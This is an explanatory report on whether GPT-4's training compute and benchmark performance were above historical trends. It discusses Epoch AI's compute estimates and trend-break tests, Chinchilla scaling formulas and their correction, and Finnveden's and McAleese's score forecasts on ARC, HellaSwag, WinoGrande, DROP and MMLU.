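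| PaLM | end of training, August 2022 | 4x to 5x | 4.1e24 to 4.5e24 | about 5 times |

The trend line starting from PaLM is lower than the one starting from GPT-3 because PaLM was below the GPT-3 line. By April 2022 the GPT-3 line had reached 4e24 to 6e24 FLOP, and PaLM used 2.5e24. Just before GPT-4's release, PaLM's compute was between a sixth and an eleventh of what the GPT-3 line implied. GPT-4 then brought the record for training compute back to that line in one step, so people could reasonably see it both as a jump and as a continuation of the trend. The record stays the same for a year or more and then multiplies, so it can follow a smooth trend on average and still be well below it before each new model.

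The choice of date has a similar effect. In AXRP's podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Epoch's director said that Epoch dates models by when they become public, because it often doesn't know when they were trained. He agreed with the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that a company could then shift the trend by announcing a model a month earlier or later. At 4x to 5x a year, one month changes the line by 12% to 14%, and the seven months between GPT-4's training and release change it by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6. Sevilla also thought that the models companies were testing internally might be two to four times larger than public ones. GPT-4 was further ahead than that in the second half of 2022, with about eight times the compute of PaLM, still the largest model that Google or OpenAI had announced.

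Dating only GPT-4 to the end of training isn't a fair comparison, though, because GPT-3 must also have been finished before its paper appeared. There is no comparable public date for GPT-3. If OpenAI also took seven months to publish GPT-3 after training it, the correction disappears. If it took three, the two delays differ by four months, and GPT-4's compute was 1.3 to 2.2 times the trend line. The last row of the table has the same problem with PaLM and adds it to PaLM's own shortfall, so the factor of five is an upper limit rather than the best estimate.

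At the other extreme, GPT-4 looks small against the trend in OpenAI's own main models. Compute for the five main GPT models in Epoch's 2024 data grew by 10.9x a year (4.0x to 62.6x). Extending that rate from GPT-3 gives 2.4e26 FLOP by March 2023, more than ten times GPT-4's compute. Epoch doesn't put much weight on a trend based on five models, especially as growth within the series was slowing. Still, Epoch wrote in a September 2025 newsletter on GPT-5's compute that OpenAI usually increases compute about 100 times from one whole-numbered GPT to the next. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a little under 70 times.

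These gaps matter only if they are large compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch's database, gives a 90% interval for GPT-4 of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP. At the low end, GPT-4 would be close to the line or below it in every row except the last. At the high end, it would be at least 1.6 times the line from GPT-3 even when dated to its release. The twofold excess over the line from PaLM is therefore about the size of a plausible error in the estimate, and the two- to threefold excess at the end of training is only just within that size. The comparisons suggest that GPT-4 was somewhat above trend for the date when OpenAI trained it, but they are too rough to establish a break.

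### Does the trend itself bend?

If GPT-4 marked the start of faster growth, the trend line should bend upwards around 2022 or 2023. Epoch tested for bends by comparing a straight line on the logarithmic chart with three alternatives: a line with a kink, where the growth rate changes at some date; a line with a discontinuity, where compute may also jump up or down; and a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising.

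A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so Epoch compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra constant. Lower scores are better, and by a common rule of thumb a difference of 10 is strong evidence for the lower-scoring curve.

For notable models, the straight line has the best score, 1,352, compared with 1,358 for the kinked line (lower is better). The kink fits best in December 2018, but the interval for its date runs from late 2013 to late 2023, nearly the whole period in which Epoch allowed a kink. Epoch says it can't rule out an acceleration.

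Compute growth in frontier models slowed around 2018. Adding a break in January 2018 to the straight-line fit lowers the BIC from 222 to about 202, and Epoch preferred the fit with the break in every one of its random samples. The interval for the break's date is October 2016 to August 2019, and growth afterwards is 4.2x a year. If the fit also lets compute jump at the break, the break moves to August 2018 and later growth rises to 4.8x a year, with almost the same BIC.

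These figures leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs from Google's DeepMind that play the board game Go. In 2017 they used over ten times more compute than any earlier model, mostly to simulate games for their own training. Including them makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower after it, and lowers the recent rate in the kinked fit to 3.3x a year. Extending that rate from GPT-3 would give 8.7e24 FLOP for March 2023 and put GPT-4's estimated compute at 2.4 times the trend line. Leaving them out is sensible for a question about language models, but it helps the case that GPT-4 was on trend.

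Epoch isn't sure what caused the slowdown. It suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computers available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of the hardware they had. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer.

Growth also slows for the ten largest language models, in June 2020 (interval April 2019 to December 2021), close to GPT-3's release. Adding a kink there lowers the BIC from 151 to 136, and growth falls to 5.0x a year after it. Allowing a jump as well gives 6.7x with practically the same BIC, so the recent rate is less certain for these models than for the frontier as a whole.

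The closest thing to a break at GPT-4 appears in the wider set of notable language models, where the discontinuous fit puts a break in November 2022, followed by growth of 71x a year. But the interval for that growth rate runs from 4x to nearly 10,000x, and the fit's BIC is 12 points worse than the straight line's. The fit has too few data points to be evidence of a break.

This kind of test is unlikely to find a break so near the end of the data. Epoch allowed breaks only where at least ten models remained on each side, and its data stopped fourteen months after GPT-4's release. A single model can also be far above a trend line without changing the trend. The two well-supported breaks in the fits came years earlier and were both slowdowns, so explaining GPT-4's compute doesn't require a new, faster trend.

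There are also reasons to expect developers to stay near the line. Epoch's breakdown of growth since 2018 gives yearly increases of about 1.7x from more chips, 1.5x from longer training and 1.4x from faster chips. To get ahead of the trend, a company has to buy more chips or run them for longer, and either gets expensive quickly. In the interview, Sevilla guessed that developers prefer to learn from a series of smaller steps because a very large run can fail. Sevilla's other guess was that they hold off because better methods and chips will make the same run cheaper later. The first guess fits OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3.5 as a test run before GPT-4.

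### The models that came after

GPT-4's training compute was unusually high compared with its competitors', even if it was about what the trend implied. *Compute-intensive models* lists 7.3e24 FLOP for Google's PaLM 2 (May 2023) and 3.9e24 for Anthropic's Claude 2 (July 2023), roughly a third and a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Inflection-2 (November 2023) used about half. These figures are mostly estimates too, and the one for PaLM 2 depends on leaked figures. No other developer's model in the table exceeded GPT-4's compute until Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023.

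The next table follows the record-holders, with the line from GPT-3 worked out as before.

| Model | Date | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Line from GPT-3 at 4x to 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | April 2022 | 2.5e24 | 4e24 to 6e24 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1.5e25 to 2.8e25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5e25 | 4e25 to 9e25 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 2.2e26 to 6.2e26 |
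| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5e26 | 3.7e26 to 1.2e27 |

All of these records except PaLM fall between the two lines. Later records did not drop back towards a lower line, as they should have if GPT-4 had been a one-off far above the trend, nor did they grow faster from GPT-4 onwards. The same pattern of a plateau followed by a jump recurred between Gemini Ultra and Grok-3, when the record did not change for fourteen months and fell to between a quarter and a twelfth of the rising trend line.

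Some of Epoch's later estimates depend partly on its earlier ones. For Gemini Ultra, Epoch combined guesses about Google's hardware with a comparison of test scores against models whose compute it had already estimated. Sevilla said the result could be off by a factor of five. Part of the evidence for Grok-3 is a statement by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that the model used about 15 times the compute of Grok-2, which in turn used more than GPT-4. To turn that into a number, Epoch used its own GPT-4 estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP, along with the size of xAI's cluster and the training time. If the GPT-4 estimate is wrong, some of the later ones are probably wrong in the same direction.

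Epoch AI's current estimate of compute growth is close to its 2024 estimate. *Trends in AI*, updated in 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Its summary of key findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives 1.5e25 to 4.6e25 FLOP for March 2023. The GPT-4 estimate is in the lower half of that range, as it was before the two additional years of data.

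The same summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although the trend line from GPT-3 had passed 2e27 FLOP, four times Grok 4's compute, by autumn 2026. Growth may have slowed, or companies may be keeping their largest runs secret. Sevilla had already noticed that leading companies were becoming more reluctant to share details of their training runs.

GPT-5 probably fell below a trend line drawn from GPT-4, which reaches 5.9e26 to 1e27 FLOP by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. According to Epoch, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. The amounts are unclear. Epoch's list of large models gives 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, apparently inferred from test scores, but Epoch also expected GPT-4.5's training to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million, which suggests a few times 1e26. Both figures are below the line's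 value for August 2025.

Epoch's explanation is that developers had found a better use for their compute. Until about September 2024, they typically used a hundred times more compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, than for post-training, which adjusts it afterwards. New post-training methods for reasoning then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, by Epoch's rough estimate. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs kept growing by about 5x a year. When GPT-4 came out, it was both the largest known model and the best-performing one, so its extra compute was an obvious possible explanation for its scores.

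## Predicting scores from compute: Lukas Finnveden's test on four benchmarks

Lukas Finnveden (2023), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, collected three posts from the forum LessWrong in which he predicted benchmark scores from compute, starting soon after GPT-3. The last post covers GPT-4, which scored above his trend line on one benchmark, on it for another and below it on two. Its average was right on trend, though he had expected it to do slightly better. Four benchmarks can't settle much, but they give no sign that GPT-4 scored far above the level predicted from its compute.

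### From compute to loss to score

Finnveden first estimates a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the model's size and training data. He then predicts its benchmark score from a curve that relates scores to loss.

The formula for the loss comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 to the results of training more than 400 language models. They then trained a model called Chinchilla according to their findings, and the formula usually goes by that name:

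reducible loss = 406.4 · N^(−0.34) + 410.7 · D^(−0.28)

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Reducible loss is the part of the loss that more parameters or data can still remove. The total loss also includes a constant, 1.69, because no model can predict text perfectly. The next table gives the formula's results for GPT-3, PaLM and a training run that uses GPT-4's estimated compute as efficiently as the formula allows.

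| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Compute-optimal run of 2.1e25 FLOP | 163 billion | 21 trillion | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The last row uses the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss when 6 × N × D equals 2.1e25. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained GPT-4 that way, but it hardly matters here, because the common rule of thumb of twenty tokens per parameter also gives 0.14. The leaked figures of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens give 0.14 too, although Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to dense models, not mixtures of experts.

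GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on too little data. About four fifths of their reducible loss comes from the data term, so their developers could have done better with smaller models and more text. By this formula, a compute-optimal run would match PaLM with about 7e23 FLOP, less than a third of what Google used. GPT-4 used about eight times PaLM's compute, but if OpenAI used it optimally, the step was equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in compute between two optimal runs. The method therefore predicts a much larger gain from GPT-4 than the raw compute figures suggest.

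Finnveden put PaLM's size and data straight into the Chinchilla formula, but he adjusted GPT-3's first. The GPT-3 paper reports results for eight model sizes. OpenAI trained all of them on 300 billion tokens, far more than its own 2020 scaling laws, by Kaplan and colleagues, recommended for the small ones. With these figures, the Chinchilla formula could predict too low a loss for the small models, because OpenAI had probably not chosen the training settings needed to benefit from so much data. So Finnveden started from the loss OpenAI had measured for each model, found the smallest size and amount of data that would reach it under the Kaplan laws, and put those numbers into the Chinchilla formula.

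This assumes that the Kaplan laws correctly describe how OpenAI's models improved, and that OpenAI and DeepMind were about equally good at training models with the sizes and amounts of data that Kaplan recommended. The two ways of placing a model give equivalent compute figures that differ by a factor of about 4 for the smallest GPT-3 models and 1.6 for the largest. A factor of 1.6 in compute changes the reducible loss by about 7%, so the 0.31 in the table is only GPT-3's approximate position on his chart.

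For the step from loss to score, he first rescaled the scores:

normalised score = (score − score from guessing) / (highest possible score − score from guessing)

Finnveden had to guess the highest possible score. Where researchers had measured human performance, he assumed a ceiling about 5 points above it. If random guessing gets 25% on a four-choice test and the ceiling is 95%, a model that gets 70% would have a normalised score of 45/70, or 64%.

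He then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the normalised scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the model's position on the chart, which increases as the logarithm of the loss falls. The constant m is the position where the curve passes 50%, and k sets how steeply it rises. If GPT-3 had a normalised score of 60% on a test and PaLM had 70%, the curve through those two points would predict 84% for GPT-4. These three numbers are invented, but they help show below how much each assumption matters.

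### How reliable the two steps are

The Chinchilla formula contains a mistake that nobody had noticed when Finnveden used it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, using the positions of the dots for model size and compute and their colours for loss. The published formula fitted these 240 points badly. DeepMind had also reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a constant that governs how to split compute between model size and data. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

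There were two causes. The paper rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, because the researchers had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed this. Besiroglu and colleagues got different constants:

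reducible loss = 482.01 · N^(−0.3478) + 2085.43 · D^(−0.3658)

The new formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the old one implied about 70. Chinchilla's practical advice therefore still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust in further tests. But that doesn't make the constants safe to use for other purposes. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

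With the corrected constants, the reducible losses become 0.19 for GPT-3, 0.13 for PaLM and 0.08 for a compute-optimal run of 2.1e25 FLOP. Finnveden fits his curves on the same scale, so the lower values matter only where they change the distances between the models. Under the old formula, loss falls by 25% from GPT-3 to PaLM and by 41% from PaLM to GPT-4, compared with 30% and 38% under the new one. The jump to GPT-4 is therefore smaller relative to the previous jump, and the curve in the invented example predicts 81% instead of 84%. The old formula may thus have made GPT-4 look slightly worse than it should. The size of the effect on Finnveden's own chart is uncertain, because his curves also use the smaller GPT-3 models, which he placed by the other method.

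Predicting scores from loss is less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse. Averaging over many tasks reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the relationship between loss and score changes between models.

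The relationship between loss and capability can change when the training data does. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss tracks capability across models of different sizes, architectures and ways of splitting text into tokens, as long as the training data stays the same. OpenAI and Google used different data for GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4. Lourie and colleagues give an example involving HellaSwag, one of Finnveden's four benchmarks. Models trained on two different collections of web text followed the same line when the researchers measured loss on one of those collections, but separate lines when they measured it on programming code. Finnveden couldn't check for this because he had only the formula's estimates of loss for PaLM and GPT-4, not measurements on a common text.

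Another method fits scores directly to compute, without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple power law describes accuracy well if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. That ratio was about 1.7 for GPT-3 and 1.4 for PaLM, but 46 for GPT-4 if the leak is right, so the direct method would be hard to apply to these three models.

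### The forecast from GPT-3 and the check against PaLM

In his first post, also called *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* and published in 2020, Finnveden grouped the benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper into 11 categories and weighted them equally. Most categories improved steadily and at similar rates as loss fell. The three exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and ANLI, a set of questions that people had written to fool language models. Scores on the first two stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose quickly, while even the largest model had only just begun to improve on ANLI. He concluded that GPT-3's performance was in line with the trend from smaller models.

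Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves. He thought straight lines would be too optimistic above 90%, since progress should slow near the ceiling. He considered S-curves a more sensible middle guess, though more likely to predict too little progress than too much. He also warned that with noisy data, it is hard to tell when an S-curve will start to flatten until there are many points past the bend.

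To turn loss into compute, Finnveden had to choose between two of the Kaplan laws, which contradict each other for very large models. One gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, but it assumes that the amount of data can grow very slowly. Training on each token just once takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. From around a trillion parameters, this is more than the total compute the law predicts is needed. He therefore used the other law, which predicts loss from model size and data.

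On that basis, Finnveden estimated that near-maximal scores would take at least a thousand times more compute, and he thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times more would be enough. Allowing for better software and possible shortages of data, he lowered this by perhaps a factor of ten. He would have been "somewhat surprised" if a hundredfold increase had been enough. GPT-4 used about 67 times GPT-3's compute, yet he described the four benchmarks he could check as almost saturated. His forecast was about the average of 11 categories, so these results don't refute it. The Chinchilla scaling results also partly explain the high scores, because by the published formula an optimal training run of GPT-4's size is worth almost 200 times GPT-3's.

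Finnveden first checked his forecast in April 2022, in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*. He fitted the S-curves only to the GPT-3 models, so PaLM's scores were a real test of the forecast. PaLM did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and about as predicted on common sense and reading comprehension. It did worse on answering factual questions, completing passages and working out what pronouns refer to. The average was "amusingly right-on-trend", but he put little weight on that because he had combined the benchmarks in arbitrary proportions.

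He also thought that PaLM looked slightly below trend after allowing for two years of better methods. One reader questioned whether the result was surprising, since Google had more or less continued the Kaplan paper's strategy. Another overlaid the Kaplan and Chinchilla charts and estimated that Chinchilla's approach would need only 1e25 FLOP to match what Kaplan's achieved with 1e27. Finnveden replied that, to his surprise, the two papers' losses seemed "pretty incomparable". A commenter explained that losses per token are hard to compare when models split text into different tokens, and even harder when the datasets differ. Finnveden's later conversion for GPT-3 avoids comparing the two kinds of loss directly.

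### PaLM 2 and GPT-4

In May 2023, Finnveden redrew the charts with an axis based on the Chinchilla formula and added Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Even without the new models, the redrawn charts predicted faster progress, because training according to the formula gets better performance from the same compute.

For PaLM 2 he relied on figures leaked to CNBC, 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which give 7.3e24 FLOP. Because he was unsure how efficient the training had been, he tried treating it as equivalent to 3.9e24 FLOP and to 1.4e25 FLOP. PaLM 2's average was slightly above the line with the smaller number and slightly below it with the larger. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether PaLM 2 was good for its compute, since it depends on an assumption that can't be checked from the scores. Google had published scores only from tests with one solved example before each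 question, so he compared them with GPT-3 and PaLM results from the same kind of test.

OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks Finnveden had been using. He used Epoch AI's estimate of about 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4's training compute and assumed the training was compute-optimal. He fitted the S-curves to results from GPT-3 and PaLM, leaving out PaLM 2 because it was tested in a different format.

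| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-4 compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (AI2 Reasoning Challenge) | answer multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren | above |
| HellaSwag | pick the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday event | on it |
| WinoGrande | work out which person or thing a pronoun refers to | below |
| DROP | answer questions about a passage, often with some arithmetic | below |
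| Average of the four | | on it |

In a WinoGrande question, the model might read that Robert got up three hours after Samuel and have to decide which of them had less time to get ready. In a DROP question, it might read what a painting sold for and calculate how far the price exceeded the estimate. Both are ordinary kinds of question, so GPT-4's shortfalls are hard to attribute to unusual tasks. PaLM had also done worse than predicted on pronoun questions like WinoGrande's, which suggests that the curve for them may be too high.

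### Why being on trend could mean being slightly below it

Finnveden had expected fine-tuning and algorithmic progress to make GPT-4 do better than a compute-optimal model trained with 2e25 FLOP. He therefore thought GPT-4 might be slightly below trend, but he called the extrapolation very noisy.

The fine-tuning argument is weak. OpenAI ran these standard benchmarks on GPT-4 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning couldn't have raised the scores.

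Algorithmic progress is a more serious complication. It means getting the same performance from less compute, for example by choosing better training text, improving the network's design or finding better training settings. A curve fitted to older models predicts what their methods would achieve with more compute. If a new model lands on the curve, its developer may have used the same methods, or used better ones and lost the benefit elsewhere. Google credited PaLM 2's gains over PaLM partly to "meticulous data selection and efficient architecture/objectives", in a report that Willison quoted on his blog in May 2023. PaLM 2 was also much smaller than PaLM, though Google used more compute to train it.

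Finnveden wrote in 2020 that he wouldn't be surprised if new methods made training 10 to 100 times more efficient within five years. At a steady pace, training would have become about 3 to 8 times more efficient between GPT-3's release and the end of GPT-4's training. If OpenAI had achieved this, GPT-4 should have scored like a model trained with older methods using 6e25 to 1.7e26 FLOP.

But Finnveden's test already includes one major improvement for GPT-4, a better balance between parameters and data. GPT-3 and PaLM needed roughly three times as much compute as a compute-optimal model with the same loss, and Finnveden assumes that OpenAI avoided this waste with GPT-4. Adding the whole factor of 3 to 8 would count that improvement twice. The curves were also fitted partly to PaLM's scores, which reflect whatever Google had learned in the two years after GPT-3, although the more numerous GPT-3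 points have more influence. The remaining improvement to expect is therefore probably smaller, and "slightly below trend" is a defensible guess but not a finding.

### How much four benchmarks can show

The assumed compute figure matters less for this test than for placing GPT-4 on the compute trend, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. With compute-optimal training, the published formula implies:

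reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.154)

Doubling compute therefore lowers the reducible loss by only about 10%. GPT-4's reducible loss would be 0.125 instead of 0.139 if it used 4.2e25 FLOP, twice the estimate, and 0.154 if it used half the estimate. Either change moves GPT-4 along the axis by about a fifth of its distance from PaLM. The higher compute figure moves it to the right, where the curve predicts a higher score, so GPT-4 looks worse for its compute, while the lower figure moves it to the left and makes it look better.

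The next table shows how this and the other assumptions affect the invented example, where GPT-3's normalised score is 60% and PaLM's is 70%.

| Assumption about GPT-4 | Predicted normalised score |
|---|---|
| 2.1e25 FLOP, published Chinchilla formula | 84% |
| half as much compute | 82% |
| twice as much compute | 86% |
| 2.1e25 FLOP, corrected Chinchilla formula | 81% |
| methods 3 to 8 times more efficient | 87% to 89% |

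The predictions all lie within eight points of each other, so the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on knowing GPT-4's compute, which is helpful because the estimate is so indirect. The narrow range also makes the test insensitive. A developer who got twice as much out of every FLOP would gain about two points, and an average over four benchmarks, some above the curve and some below it, can easily be off by that much.

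Saturation makes the problem worse because the curve is almost flat near the ceiling, and Finnveden's ceilings are partly guesses. If he set a ceiling two points too high, GPT-4 would seem to fall short of the prediction even if it had answered every question that can be answered reliably. He wrote in 2022 that harder tests such as MMLU should be more informative, but his series doesn't include MMLU because it wasn't among the GPT-3 paper's benchmarks.

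The choice of benchmarks also changes the forecast for later models. One reader of the 2023 post inferred from the GPT-4 chart that reaching a normalised score of 95% would take less than a hundredfold increase in compute. Finnveden replied that he would instead use the chart with all the benchmarks and only GPT-3 and PaLM. The trend on that chart pointed to 90% with roughly ten times more compute and 95% with about a thousand times more. He saw no reason to expect the new models to change this forecast much, since they seemed roughly on trend wherever he could check.

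### Whether an S-curve is the right shape

Ethan Caballero, a machine-learning researcher, objected in the comments that S-curves don't extrapolate accurately for neural networks. He recommended a formula that he had published the year before with three colleagues. A plain power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) join several such lines with smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one break the formula is:

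y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is an error rate or another measure of performance, and x is the quantity being scaled up, such as compute or data. The limit that y approaches is a, b sets the height of the curve, c₀ is the slope before the break, and c₁ is how much the slope changes there. The break is at d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. Unlike an S-curve, this curve can level off near the ceiling differently from how it rises from the level of guessing.

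Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula and four older ones to smaller-scale results, then compared the predictions for larger scales. Their formula was the most accurate on 75% of 20 language tasks and 69% of the image tasks. One of the older formulas reduces to Finnveden's kind of S-curve when one of its constants equals 1. It was the most accurate on none of the language tasks and 14% of the image tasks. This supports the objection, though in several cases the S-shaped formula was only slightly less accurate. The comparison also varied the amount of training data, and its question-answering and reasoning results come from a model with 262 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leaked total for GPT-4.

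Even with the broken formula, a sharp break is hard to predict in advance. Performance on four-digit addition began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but the researchers could predict the rest of the curve only if they included results from models with at least 720 examples, well past the break. When another LessWrong user raised this problem, Caballero replied that a very large number of repeated training runs makes it possible to predict a smooth break from earlier data, but not a sharp one. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) concludes more broadly that such extrapolations are inherently uncertain, even with flexible formulas, and that a single best-fitting curve hides this uncertainty.

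Finnveden thought his data were too noisy for the method. From skimming the paper, he understood the method to mean roughly extending a line through the last few points, and individual benchmark scores jump around too much for that. As a compromise, he suggested ignoring scores below about 50% and fitting a power law to the rest. He found it plausible that a model's early progress beyond guessing is a poor guide to how fast it will approach the maximum. But for predicting GPT-4, he had only eight model sizes per benchmark, from GPT-3 and PaLM, and the compromise would discard some of them. With one break, the paper's formula has six constants to fit, compared with two for his S-curve.

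## Whether the MMLU score exceeded what compute predicted

GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU's questions correctly, 11 points more than any earlier model in OpenAI's comparison. Finnveden's series doesn't cover MMLU, but another LessWrong user published a forecast a month before the release. The forecast was seven to eight points too low, it seems mainly because it assumed too little training compute. Rerunning it with later compute estimates gives 87% to 88%. Other reasonable ways of extending the earlier scores give anything from about 80% to 96%, so the MMLU result is poor evidence that GPT-4 was better than its compute implied.

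### A forecast from February 2023

Stephen McAleese made the forecast in a post called *GPT-4 Predictions*. He guessed how much compute GPT-4 had used, and from that its parameters and training tokens. He then used the Chinchilla formula to calculate a loss from the parameters and tokens, and predicted the MMLU score from that loss using a straight line fitted to five earlier models. The last column below comes from refitting that line to his figures.

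| Model | Estimated loss | MMLU | Score on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4, as forecast | 1.873 | | 78.9% |

Gopher is a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained shortly before Chinchilla. The losses include the formula's constant of 1.69. The line itself is:

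MMLU score = 53.6 + 203 × (1.997 − loss)

Each reduction of 0.01 in the loss therefore adds about two points. The post's prediction was 78.9%, and McAleese later quoted it as 79.4%. Either score would have beaten the record at the time, Flan-PaLM's 75.2%.

### Too little compute, or the wrong line?

A forecast like this can fail because the compute estimate is wrong or because the trend line relating loss to score is wrong. Only the second error would suggest that GPT-4 did unusually well for its compute.

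The compute guess was certainly low. It was the pre-release median of 5.6e24 FLOP, about a quarter of the later estimates. The MMLU forecast assumed even less, because he calculated the loss for a model with 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which would take only 4.2e24 FLOP. His post contains enough data to redo the calculation with other inputs:

| Assumption about GPT-4 | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Predicted MMLU |
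|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens (the forecast) | 4.2e24 | 1.873 | 78.9% |
| 200 billion parameters, 4.7 trillion tokens (his median compute) | 5.6e24 | 1.865 | 80.5% |
| 280 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens (a row in his table of optimal models) | 1.9e25 | 1.834 | 86.9% |
| 280 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens (the leak) | 2.2e25 | 1.830 | 87.7% |

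Given roughly the right compute, McAleese's method would have predicted an MMLU score about one point too high. This evidence suggests that the forecast missed entirely because of the compute guess, and that GPT-4 scored about as well as its size and data implied.

That agreement is partly luck, though. GPT-3 is almost nine points below the line and Gopher almost six above it, although the two have nearly the same estimated loss. With only five data points and that much scatter, a standard 90% prediction interval for a new model with a loss of 1.834 runs from 66% to above 100%. The line also can't hold at the lowest losses, because it reaches 100% at a loss of 1.77 and gives a score of 116% at 1.69, the loss of a perfect predictor of text.

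Two reasonable changes to the method give quite different answers. One is to use the corrected Chinchilla constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. The other is to leave out GPT-J, which scored barely above guessing. Like the scores of the smaller versions of GPT-3, its score is little help in estimating how fast scores rise once models do better than guessing, but it strongly affects the slope of a straight-line fit. The next table repeats the calculation for 280 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens.

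| Models used for the line | Published Chinchilla constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 87% | 79% |
| Without GPT-J | 93% | 90% |

GPT-4 beat the prediction by almost eight points if the constants are corrected but GPT-J is kept, and fell short by four to six if GPT-J is dropped. Dropping it seems better, for the reason above, but then the line is fitted to four models and its slope depends heavily on GPT-3's low score.

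The middle step, the loss, can't be checked. After the release, McAleese compared his forecast of 1.87 with the roughly 1.2 bits per word that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, which he converted to 1.73 nats, the formula's unit. He should have multiplied by 0.69, which gives 0.83. Even the correct figure couldn't test the forecast, because OpenAI measured it on its own code and the Chinchilla formula describes DeepMind's general text. He also worked backwards from GPT-4's MMLU score to a loss of about 1.85, but testing the forecast against that would be circular.

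### Was the forecast 8% off or 50% off?

McAleese judged his MMLU forecast "fairly accurate". He had predicted 79.4% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, a relative error of 8.1% (7.0/86.4). A reader of his follow-up thought this was the wrong way to measure the error. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, but it got 13.6% wrong, so McAleese had predicted about 50% more errors than GPT-4 made.

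McAleese replied that his figure followed the usual definition of percentage error. Another commenter gave the example of a 91% forecast and a 99% result. The relative error is only about 8%, but the forecast predicts nine wrong answers in a hundred when there was actually one. McAleese answered that two students with those marks would both get an A. The commenter then compared flights that are 99% safe with flights that are 99.99999% safe. They differ by about 1% on McAleese's measure, but the first rate means dozens of crashes an hour worldwide and the second about one a year.

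Both calculations are correct, but the error rate is more informative about a trend. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so a forecast of 80% can never be more than 20 points too low. Relative errors in accuracy are therefore always small near the top, and a forecaster who predicted 90% for every future model would soon seem accurate. Each remaining point also takes more compute to gain than the last. The ceiling may be lower than 100%, too. If 5% of the questions had wrong or ambiguous answers, McAleese would have predicted 15.6 avoidable errors per hundred questions when the actual number was 8.6, an overestimate of about 80%.

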